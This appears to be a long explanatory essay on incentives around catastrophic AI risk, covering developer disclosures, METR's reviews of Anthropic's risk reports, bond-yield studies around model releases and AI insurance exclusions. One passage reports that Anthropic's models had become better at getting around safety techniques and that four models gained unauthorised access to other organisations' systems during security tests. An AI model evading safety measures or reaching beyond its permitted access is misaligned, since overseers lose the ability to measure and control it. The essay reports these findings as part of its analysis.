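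Trout recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, which would benefit his employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, because it sells services in the AI insurance market. He states that he did the research before joining and that the company didn't pay for it. His finding that the largest developers are probably not judgment-proof at $20 billion also weakens the textbook argument for compulsory insurance, so he hasn't reported only the points that favour it.

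Insurers have mixed motives. They can sell more cover to frightened customers, but they may also underprice a risk to win business. Some have helped hide information. According to Trout, lawyers supplied by insurers after cyberattacks have sometimes stopped investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Whether insurers would correct developers' incentives in practice is a separate question.

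### Why the least worried firm goes first

These incentives apply even to a company that knows the true risk, and many companies don't know it. People tend either to treat very small probabilities as zero or to exaggerate them greatly, and they struggle to take seriously an event they can't easily picture. Optimists may estimate the average risk correctly but think their own is lower. For example, a founder might know that 2% of similar projects end in disaster and still be sure that the risk for their own project is 0.5%.

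Trout reports that research on managers has found the same biases inside companies. Older firms handle rare dangers better, particularly in industries that have already had a catastrophe. Frontier AI developers are mostly young companies, and their industry has not yet had a catastrophe.

Even when developers share no bias, competition can select the one that most underestimates the risk. Suppose a new kind of model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and five developers estimate that chance at 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 3.5%, which average to the true figure. Releasing the model would earn each of them $0.8 billion, and a disaster would cost each of them $100 billion, so release looks worthwhile only to a developer that puts the risk below 0.8%. The developer with the 0.5% estimate releases the model, expecting a net gain of $0.3 billion. At the true probability, it should expect to lose $1.2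 billion.

Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder is often whoever most overestimated the item's value. The problem gets worse with more competitors. If each developer's estimate is equally likely to be any of the five figures, the chance that at least one developer estimates 0.5% is 36% with two developers, 67% with five and 89% with ten.

The developer that estimates the risk at 0.5% could protect itself by asking why the other four are holding back. But it may not know their estimates, and they might be holding back because they lack money or computing power. Its lower estimate might also be right if its safeguards are better than theirs.

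The winner's curse doesn't explain every decision to go ahead. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. His company still trains frontier models. Since his estimate of the danger isn't low, a better explanation is the race between developers, or a belief that others would build the technology anyway and less carefully.

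### Doom marketing

Critics also accuse developers of exaggerating the danger of AI to make their products sound powerful. They reason that a model capable of ending civilisation would presumably also be capable of routine business work, such as accounting. They also argue that nobody can sue a company over a prediction about the distant future, and that warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms for which people can sue now, such as copyright infringement.

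Fear of AI harms may also lead to rules that favor large companies. If a safety law costs every developer $50 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on compliance, while a start-up with $100 million in revenue spends 50%. The large company can lobby for the law on safety grounds and also benefit because the expense might drive smaller competitors out of the market.

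Commercial incentives can distort firms' estimates of risk even if nobody lies. Founders who talk about enormous stakes may attract more money and better recruits, so companies whose founders sincerely hold alarming views could come to dominate the industry. The State of AI, a website that covers AI companies, accepts that talk of doom has been good for Anthropic.

One reply is that many of the people who worry have little to sell. The AI researchers in the survey that Jones cites gave sizeable estimates of existential risk, and few of them can have had a large stake in any one company's sales. Another is that warnings also hurt the companies that issue them. They attract regulators and alarm customers, and after an accident they help victims show that the company had foreseen the harm. Neither reply proves that the warnings are accurate, since a company can exaggerate a real danger.

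A company can also exaggerate some risks while understating others. Warnings about AI in general make the technology sound powerful, while reassurance about a particular model helps to sell it. So a developer that warns the public about extinction might still be playing down a problem in its own laboratory.

### What Anthropic told investors

One way to test these accusations is to compare what a company tells different audiences, but this can reveal differences more easily than the motives behind them. A prospectus may differ from an essay because it serves a different purpose and lawyers review it line by line. Consistency doesn't prove honesty, because a company could mislead every audience in the same way.

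Amodei told the general public in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to use it. Nolan reports that Anthropic also told investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Before Anthropic published the prospectus, The State of AI predicted that the company would instead present such fears as regulatory, reputational and liability risks, which the prospectus also included.

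Some readers thought Anthropic's prospectus was still too mild. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to look like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complained that it contained little about the risks to people other than investors, and called for a second prospectus to cover them.

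If Anthropic used fear to raise money, it would be odd for the company to tone down that fear in a document for prospective shareholders. This counts against the simplest version of the doom marketing theory, but it doesn't rule out that the company frightens the public to gain attention and then reassures investors.

The length of the risk section in Anthropic's IPO filing is weak evidence either way. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, compares the section's 69,800 words with 15,600 in Meta's filing. But Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400, so companies that aren't known for predicting catastrophe can also write long risk sections.

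Specific admissions of risk are more informative than general ones, because customers and opposing lawyers can use them against the firm. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well they follow its intentions "may decline as a result". According to Mills, it also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

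*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that insurance didn't fully cover Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and that the cost of insuring its directors is rising. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without a limit. The judgment-proof formula applies to these promises too, because Anthropic can't pay more than it has. Anthropic also warns that a catastrophe might exhaust the insurance industry.

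Anthropic disclosed that its insurance had left it to pay part of a copyright bill, which a company that cared only about seeming powerful would be unlikely to volunteer. But securities law requires companies to disclose important risks, so such admissions are weak evidence that Anthropic would have made them without that requirement.

### One report in two versions

Anthropic wrote a public and a private version of its August 2026 risk report. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, read both. In the public version, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, according to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

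METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic announced in a November 10 amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

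The sentence in the public report was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two, but Anthropic left out its own doubts. The omission made the company's progress look slower and its position safer. A company that wanted to advertise its power would have rounded up. This is the best evidence here that a developer understated a risk to the public, although the gap was small and METR did not disagree about the immediate danger. Anthropic might have wanted to avoid scrutiny, protect a competitive secret, or just be brief.

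METR then made its own estimate of a related quantity, how fast Anthropic's models are improving. Most of the team concluded that on well-specified tasks the rate was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025. They would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration.

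Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them for the same reason.

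A company hiding bad news might offer the same explanation, but it is plausible here because a method that speeds up one developer's research would speed up the whole race if rivals copied it. An outsider can't tell which motive was stronger without seeing the redacted material.

METR has its own interests, since it depends on developers for access. It took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, but it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed another part of the August report in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. They state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. Reviewers who know about a veto might soften a draft before the company sees it, but METR's later criticism of the same report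 suggests that it was willing to displease Anthropic.

### Employees who speak out

Staff can know about risks that their employer plays down, and some have spoken publicly. An Anthropic researcher resigned in 2026, warning that frontier developers are "gambling with our lives", according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, and a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Sceptics suspected a stunt ahead of the share sale. The State of AI describes this suspicion as understandable but a poor fit with the details.

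Someone who resigns gives up more than a company does by issuing a press release, so a resignation is better evidence of sincerity. But a sincere employee can be wrong, and people who aren't worried about the risk seldom resign to say so. The colleague's estimate was also no higher than the range Amodei himself had given, so it doesn't reveal anything management was keeping from the public.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", in a dispute about what employees may tell an outside evaluator. The Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026) that an internal investigation found that they had broken policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

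The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule about confidential information, and the rule may have made it harder for METR to learn about a risk. To judge OpenAI's motive, an outsider would need to see the messages and know how the company had treated employees who shared equally sensitive but reassuring information.

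Whatever the motive, other employees will report fewer problems if they conclude that they could lose their jobs for reporting one to an evaluator. Managers and evaluators would then underestimate the risk, even if nobody at the company meant to mislead them.

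## What bond and stock prices show about expected AI risk

Managers may have reasons to hide what they believe about AI risk, but investors who trade on a false belief lose money. A pension fund that buys a 20-year government bond is betting on what the next 20 years will be like, even if nobody at the fund has mentioned AI. If enough investors change their minds about how rich or safe the world will be, the bond's price changes.

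A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding the bond until the borrower repays. When the price rises, the yield falls, because the buyer pays more for the same repayment. The real interest rate is the yield minus expected inflation.

In a 2023 forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that advanced AI should raise real interest rates whether it goes well or badly. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer or to die within ten years, so borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract savings. Because real rates were low, they concluded that investors did not expect such AI within ten years. They developed the argument formally in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

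### The interest-rate formula

In a simple version of the theory, the real interest rate over the next year is approximately

r = ρ + δ + γg − ½γ²σ²

- ρ is impatience, the return that people want just for waiting a year.
- δ is the extinction hazard, the chance that everyone dies during the year.
- g is the expected growth of consumption, meaning what people spend on goods and services.
- γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 2, someone who becomes twice as rich values an extra dollar a quarter as much.
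- σ is uncertainty, the standard deviation of growth.

Suppose impatience is 0.5%, expected growth is 1%, uncertainty is 2%, γ is 2 and nobody expects extinction. The real rate is then 0.5% + 2% − 0.08%, or about 2.4%. The table shows what happens if investors change one belief at a time.

| New belief | Change in the real rate |
|---|---|
| Consumption will grow by 3% a year instead of 1% | Up 4 points |
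| There is a 1% chance of extinction each year | Up 1 point |
| Uncertainty about growth is 10% instead of 2% | Down 1.9 points |
| There is a 1% chance each year that consumption halves | Down 3 points |

Uncertainty lowers the rate because people save more when they are less sure of their future income. The last row needs a separate calculation because the formula assumes growth follows a bell curve, which leaves out sudden disasters.

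If there is a 1% chance that consumption will halve next year and the government will still pay its debts, a dollar in that outcome would be worth four times as much to people as before. A bond that pays $1 next year is therefore worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.03 times what it would be worth without the danger, so its price rises and the real rate falls by about three percentage points. If the 1% danger is extinction, the second term is zero, so the bond is worth only 0.99 times as much and the real rate rises by about one point.

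This difference weakens the argument from low rates. Cyberattacks, financial disruption and most pandemics are survivable, so investors who feared that AI would cause them could push real rates down. Low rates are some evidence that investors don't expect extinction or explosive growth soon, but not that they feel safe.

One reader of the forum post also doubted that people who expect doom would stop saving. Savers might plan for the futures in which they survive, just as a card player who is losing plays for the draw that could still win.

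### Bond yields around 30 model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) tests whether yields on US government bonds, called Treasuries, changed when investors learned something new about AI. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. It examines both ordinary Treasuries and TIPS, whose payments rise with inflation.

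The economists measured yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 trading days after it, and repeated the analysis with 15 days on each side. They started before the release because some outsiders get early access. METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. Sixteen of the 30 release dates fell in 2025, so many windows overlapped, and they used a regression to separate the effects of neighbouring releases.

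Yields fell by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after the release. Most of the fall began 10 to 15 trading days before it.

Many other events move bond yields. For instance, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. To find out how often chance would produce such a fall, Andrews and Farboodi replaced the real dates with random ones from the same years 5,000 times. After correcting for having tested many kinds of bond, they found a p-value of 0.039 for the 15-day window, meaning random dates would produce a change this extreme about 4% of the time. The p-value for the 30-day window was 0.13.

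Using random dates does not account for the possibility that developers respond to each other's releases. A second test kept the real spacing between releases and shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days, which gave p-values of 0.08 for the shorter window and 0.15 for the longer one. The evidence for a fall in the weeks around a release is thus fairly good, but the evidence that it lasts six weeks is weaker.

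The results were stronger when the economists accounted for how forecasts changed around each release. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell significantly only around the 17, with corrected p-values of 0.007 and 0.04 for the two windows in the random-date test. In a third test, yields tended to fall most around the releases where the forecast date moved forward most, but only in the shorter window.

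Yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases, which is odd if investors were reacting only to the speed of progress. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even these releases contained some good news. Forecasters slightly raised their average estimate of the chance that human-level AI would exist by 2040 around the time of these releases.

The economists then used an extended version of the interest-rate formula to estimate how investors' beliefs might have changed. With γ at 2, the average release corresponds to a drop of either 0.049 percentage points in expected annual growth or 0.098 points in the annual chance of an extreme outcome, meaning extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Investors would have no use for repayment in either extreme, so bond prices can't show which one they expect. Changes in uncertainty seemed to contribute little.

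These drops look too large if they accumulate across releases. Thirty releases would have cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 2.9 percentage points. The chance can't go below zero, so investors would have had to put it at 2.9% a year or more at the start, which is about 45% over 20 years, unless other news kept raising it between releases. If only this chance had changed, the prices of ordinary Treasuries and TIPS with the same repayment date would have moved by the same proportion. Instead, long-dated Treasuries became slightly more expensive relative to TIPS, so something else probably changed as well.

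In the paper's September 2025 version, a year earlier, Andrews and Farboodi used 15 release dates from 2023 and 2024, included the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and compared median changes. They estimated that the annual chance of an extreme outcome dropped by 0.208 points per release, about twice the later figure. Yields moved no more than usual around those releases, but they fell with unusual consistency. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought they might find rising growth expectations, and called the fall "very, very surprising".

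In 2025 the economists mainly read the fall as a sign that investors expected less growth or fewer extreme outcomes. By 2026 they treated this as one of several explanations and accepted that they couldn't tell from their data which was correct.

### Other explanations for the fall

Companies' spending on AI suggests high expectations of growth. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) infer from this spending that long-term growth should average about 7% a year, with substantial risk, and that the real return on safe assets should rise by about half a percentage point.

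Yields might fall even when investors become more optimistic about growth. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that when the economy grows faster, the US government collects much more tax but spends only a little more. It can then repay its debts more easily, so its bonds become safer and more valuable. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of the debt and, if investors fully priced it in, cut yields by about 0.7 points. At that rate, about 0.013 points of extra growth would be enough to produce the 0.09-point fall they report around 17 releases.

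This explanation requires a much smaller change in beliefs than the first one, but it depends on Congress keeping the extra revenue. Tax cuts in 2001 and 2003 used up the surpluses of the late 1990s within a few years. Andrews and Farboodi also found little consistent change in the price of contracts that pay out if the US government defaults, which should have become cheaper if investors thought US debt was safer.

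AI could also make a minority rich and leave other people worried. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a model by the economist Caleb Maresca in which growth rises from 2% to 11% while the rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. The people who buy safe bonds may gain little from AI shares and fear for their wages, so they save more. *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) reaches a similar result because the gains go to wealthy households, which save more of what they receive. But an earlier paper by Maresca, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), found that people would compete to build up wealth before the technology arrived, which could push interest rates up. The same belief about AI can therefore lead to higher or lower interest rates in a model, depending on how people save.

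*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) studied the releases of 24 closed models, which their developers kept control of, and 23 open-weight models, which anyone could download and modify. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, long-term yields fell by about 0.1 points for closed models and rose by about 0.1 points for open ones, a pattern that none of the explanations above obviously predicts. When the two groups were combined, the effect was close to zero.

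Open and closed models use similar technology, so investors may care about who will profit from AI as well as how capable it is. Companies may also borrow more to build their own systems when they can download a model. Björkegren found no meaningful difference based on a model's performance. He also found none based on the direction in which AI forecasts moved, though Andrews and Farboodi later did. In some of his tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend. The difference between open and closed releases was more robust, but he warns that all of these results rest on little data.

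Looking only at release dates also misses most of the change in interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, report that many estimates of the long-run real rate in the United States have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. But in three-day windows around AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. This modest decline supports the finding that rates fall around releases, and it means release news doesn't explain the overall rise.

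AI companies can also raise yields by borrowing. Fortune (2026) reports market analyst Ed Yardeni's argument that investors are putting so much money into AI companies' bonds that the government has to pay more to borrow. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) lists inflation, doubts about the central bank and the size of the national debt among the other pressures on yields. A rise in yields therefore doesn't show that investors have become more afraid of extinction.

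### AI shares as insurance against AI

Some investors may buy AI companies' shares because they are worried about their jobs, so high share prices don't necessarily reflect optimism. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models investors who buy AI shares because the shares would pay well if AI took away much of their income. Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write everything after the preface. In the preface, he discloses that one of the paper's three propositions, about when people would choose to block AI development, is incorrect as written.

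In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in AI productivity. If it happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less. Dividends from AI shares roughly triple, while those from other shares rise by 20%. Since γ is 4, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the leap as before, so AI shares provide money when the household needs it most.

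Households can't buy stakes in private AI companies or in companies that don't exist yet, so they can't protect themselves as fully as they otherwise could. Instead, they bid up the AI shares on the market. With a 1% annual chance of a singularity and no risk of extinction, AI shares cost 26.5 times their annual dividends, compared with 13.3 times for other shares.

The risk of extinction weakens this motive because the shares are worthless to a household that doesn't survive. If one in five singularities kills everyone, the price of AI shares falls to 20.5 times dividends, compared with 12.0 for other shares, and the premium shrinks from about 100% to about 70%. A high price for AI shares could therefore reflect fear of losing a job to AI, but fear of extinction would lower the price.

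Chen's numbers show that hedging against AI risk could matter, but they don't establish that it explains actual share prices. The paper compares the technology-heavy NASDAQ index with the broader S&P 500, but the NASDAQ includes many companies that don't sell AI, and higher profits could explain much of the gap between the two. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change in the S&P 500 or chipmaker Nvidia's share price around model releases. Even if investors have a strong motive to hedge, buying shares protects only the buyer and doesn't make AI systems safer or set aside money for the people they harm.

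### Few events, and no reward for predicting extinction

Thirty releases in just over three years is a small sample. Andrews and Farboodi found similar results after dropping any single date, but dropping some combinations of two or three dates removed the statistical significance. The repeated fall in yields is also puzzling. Under the efficient market hypothesis, prices already reflect what investors know and expect, so progress they had predicted should hardly move prices. Either releases kept surprising investors in the same direction, or yields tended to drift back up between releases, or some of the pattern is chance.

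More releases would help with these problems, but not with extinction. Suppose a trader believes there is a 2% chance of extinction each year and everyone else believes there is none. By the formula, she thinks the real interest rate should be two percentage points higher. She can borrow long-term bonds and sell them, hoping to buy them back at a lower price when rates rise. She makes money only if other investors come to share her fear before extinction occurs, because she can't collect afterward. Until they do, she pays the cost of holding the position every year.

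She could instead borrow money and spend it now, but lenders limit how much she can borrow, and she has to repay them if the disaster doesn't come. The ticket in Carlsmith's example pays $100 in a catastrophe, but if the catastrophe is extinction, nobody would be left to spend the money.

Traders who think a company's shares are too cheap can buy them and profit if they are right, and their buying pushes the price towards its proper level. This correction is much weaker for extinction risk because traders would gain little from being right, so real interest rates could stay low even if some well-informed investors were very worried. But traders can profit from correct bets on survivable harms as long as someone sells a contract for the particular loss, and insurance premiums are the prices of such contracts.

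## What insurers cover and exclude

Until recently, few insurance policies mentioned AI. A liability policy typically covers injuries and damage that a company causes to other people, unless the policy excludes the cause. If a shop's chatbot gives advice that harms a customer, the insurer may therefore have to pay, even if nobody considered chatbots when setting the premium. Cover for AI losses that a policy neither explicitly grants nor excludes is called silent AI cover.

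By late 2026, many American insurers had permission to exclude AI from their ordinary policies, and a few insurers were selling policies written specifically for it.

### Cover that insurers never priced

Insurers set premiums largely from past claims, so they can start covering a new kind of loss before their prices reflect it. Suppose an insurer charges $10,000 a year for a policy that has cost it an average of $8,000 in claims. Its customers then adopt AI tools, which give each of them a 1% chance per year of an additional $500,000 claim. Expected claims rise by $5,000 to $13,000, so the insurer loses an average of $3,000 a year on each policy. With 50 such customers, it has about a 60% chance of receiving no AI claims in the first year, so it may not notice the added risk.

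Insurers often don't know which customers use AI. The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed people in the London insurance market in 2025. According to CSIS, most of their answers were based on opinion rather than data because underwriters collected little information about how customers used AI.

AI can also turn one mistake into many claims. For example, a wrongly set up AI vision system on a production line can pass thousands of defective products before anyone notices (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*).

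The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, estimated in July 2026 that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in silent cover and "largely unpriced", according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks*. That percentage doesn't show how large the exposure is. AIUC sells AI insurance, and Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* reports that some in the industry think the warnings are overstated for that reason. AIUC's co-authors included researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, which would benefit if insurers offered more cover.

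Policies that are silent on AI, neither covering nor excluding it explicitly, are risky for customers too. Risk & Insurance's *Worried About AI Risk?* recounts that after the NotPetya cyberattack in 2017, companies without cyber insurance claimed on their property policies and insurers resisted. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over roughly $1.4 billion until January 2024. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that silent AI can raise harder questions than silent cyber did. A court may have to decide whether AI caused the loss, was a tool that someone used to cause it, was the product that failed, or just happened to be involved.

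### The Verisk and Berkley exclusions

Verisk's Insurance Services Office writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional exclusions for generative AI. Three of them apply to general liability insurance and took effect in January 2026. In a general liability policy, Coverage A pays for bodily injury and property damage, and Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", such as defamation. Insurers can also sell separate cover for harm from a company's products or finished work.

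W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, wrote a broader exclusion for three other kinds of insurance. Directors and officers insurance covers managers sued over how they ran the company. Errors and omissions insurance covers mistakes in professional work, and fiduciary insurance covers people who manage money for others, as in a pension plan.

| Exclusion | Insurance it changes | What it removes |
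|---|---|---|
| Verisk CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| Verisk CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
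| Berkley PC 51380 | Directors and officers, errors and omissions, fiduciary | Claims over any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

If an insurer adds the CG 40 48 endorsement to a company's policy, the company loses cover for defamation by its chatbot but keeps cover for injuries caused by the chatbot's advice. The CG 40 47 endorsement removes cover for both.

Verisk defines generative AI as a learning system that is trained on data and can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* by the Big "I", the American association of independent insurance agents. The definition clearly includes chatbots and image generators. It less clearly includes the vision system in Lyons's example, though an insurer could argue that "pass" or "reject" is a response.

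In the new AI exclusions, the words "arising out of" may matter more than the definition of AI. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a builder who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. A lawyer told the trade publication Claims Journal, in an article republished by Carrier Management, that no leading court case has yet shown how judges will read the exclusions.

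Berkley's exclusion applies to every kind of AI, and the AI can belong to "any person or entity", so a supplier's software might count. It also applies to a company's failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Because the exclusion extends to "alleged" use of AI, if shareholders sue a bank's directors claiming that its AI approved bad loans, the directors could lose their cover even if it later turns out that a person approved every loan.

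Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They classed 39 as excluded under Berkley's wording but only three under Verisk's. These numbers exaggerate the difference, because they counted a threat under Verisk's forms only if the published wording captured it directly. They accept that a court could read "arising out of" much more widely.

### Filing an exclusion and using it

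Verisk publishes the wording of an exclusion, an insurer files it with a state regulator, and the regulator approves it or lets a deadline pass. The insurer can then attach the exclusion to a customer's policy, often at renewal. The customer loses cover only at this last step, and less is known about it than about the earlier ones.

Rosanes reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, found 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by July 31, 2026, up from none in mid-2025. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The records cover forms that insurers may use, so the count doesn't measure how many policies contain an exclusion. One insurer can also produce dozens of records by filing in dozens of states.

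Regulators have rarely objected to AI exclusions. CSIS cites a report in The Information that they approved more than 80% of insurers' requests. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from Big "I", gives an approval rate of just over 41% for early 2026, but a rejection rate below 1%. The two reports may count different filings, or the second may include many still awaiting a decision. The second report's figures imply that regulators approved at least 97% of the filings they either approved or rejected. Their reasons for rejecting exclusions included overly broad wording and a missing definition of generative AI.

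Big "I" also reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the filings. About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess insurance, which pays for losses above the limit of a company's basic policy. Companies may therefore lose cover for the largest losses first.

Insurers can file an exclusion just to keep the option of using it. AIG, one of the largest American insurers, filed one but says it has no current plans to use it. More than 60 insurance groups have filed, and Phillips (2026), in *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot*, notes that not all of them have gone beyond filing. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Claims Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Competition may also discourage insurers from excluding AI, since a business that uses AI every day can switch to an insurer that doesn't exclude it.

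People who sell related products make bolder claims. A co-founder of Testudo, which sells AI insurance, predicted that 95% of insurers would use the exclusions immediately. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help underwriters price AI risk, thinks most companies don't know they have lost cover (Hinton, 2026, *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*). They may be right, but a count of filings isn't enough to tell. Someone would need to examine a representative sample of policies renewed in 2026.

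### One outage, four policies

In September 2026, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM published four examples of AI losses: a deepfake payment fraud, a data breach, a faulty output that harms someone else, and an outage at an AI provider. *One AI Failure, Four Policies* (Hinton, 2026) points out that their report says each example involves different policies but doesn't name the policies.

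Suppose a company controls the heating in 200 office buildings with a generative AI model that it rents from an outside provider, and the provider's service fails for three days in January. The company loses $2 million of income. Pipes freeze and cause $1 million of damage to clients' buildings, and tenants whose buildings were undamaged but too cold to use claim $1.5 million for lost business. The company has property, cyber, general liability, and errors and omissions insurance.

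The company would first try to recover the lost $2 million through its property and cyber policies. Property insurance usually replaces lost income only if something physical, such as a fire, damaged the company's own premises. The cyber policy might pay for a supplier's failure, but some policies cover only failures caused by an attack, not a malfunction, or cover only certain suppliers. The insurer Chubb advises buyers in a checklist to ask whether their policy covers an AI vendor's outage.

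General liability insurance would normally cover the damage from the burst pipes. If the insurer has added CG 40 47, an exclusion for generative AI, it could argue that the damage arose out of generative AI. The company could reply that the damage arose because the AI wasn't running.

The tenants' $1.5 million is a financial loss without injury or property damage, so the company would probably claim under its errors and omissions policy. Berkley's exclusion could remove that cover.

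The company could still seek compensation from the AI provider. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and CSIS reports that other developers offer similar terms. If the provider in this example has such a contract and the company paid it $300,000 in that period, the company could recover at most that amount. In the worst case, it would bear $4.2 million of the $4.5 million loss despite having four policies. With better wording in each policy, it might pay little more than its deductibles.

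The company also needs evidence of what happened. S-RM's Joani Green warns that ordinary computer logs may not be enough, because investigators may need records of what people asked the model, how it answered and what it did. Without those records, the company could lose a claim that its policy covers.

The provider's other customers may claim at the same time, and Leung and colleagues found no public product that covers such a build-up of losses across many policyholders.

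*Worried About AI Risk?*, however, argues that most AI losses are already covered, because exclusions are mainly a problem in general liability. Berkley's exclusion doesn't fit this argument, but it doesn't show how common such wording is.

CSIS cites a table from the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, that compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy. Of its 112 combinations, 90 are marked "Excluded". One policy may cover a risk that others exclude, so this count doesn't show how many risks are uninsured. If exactly one policy covered each of the 14 risks, 98 combinations would still be exclusions. The number of risks that no policy covers would be more useful, but CSIS notes only that there are some.

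### Policies written for AI

Several insurers and agencies now sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has offered aiSure since 2018. The customer and Munich Re agree on a target, such as 95% accuracy, and the policy pays if the model falls short. Armilla, an agency backed by Lloyd's insurers, covers model underperformance, invented output and regulatory violations up to $25 million. Armilla requires ongoing checks of the model's quality, according to Risk & Insurance's *Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge*.

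AIUC offers up to $50 million in coverage and has the most demanding published conditions. Its customers must be certified against its own safety standard, AIUC-1, and outside evaluators test them every quarter. AIUC profits from selling insurance based on that standard, but it loses money if unsafe products meet the standard.

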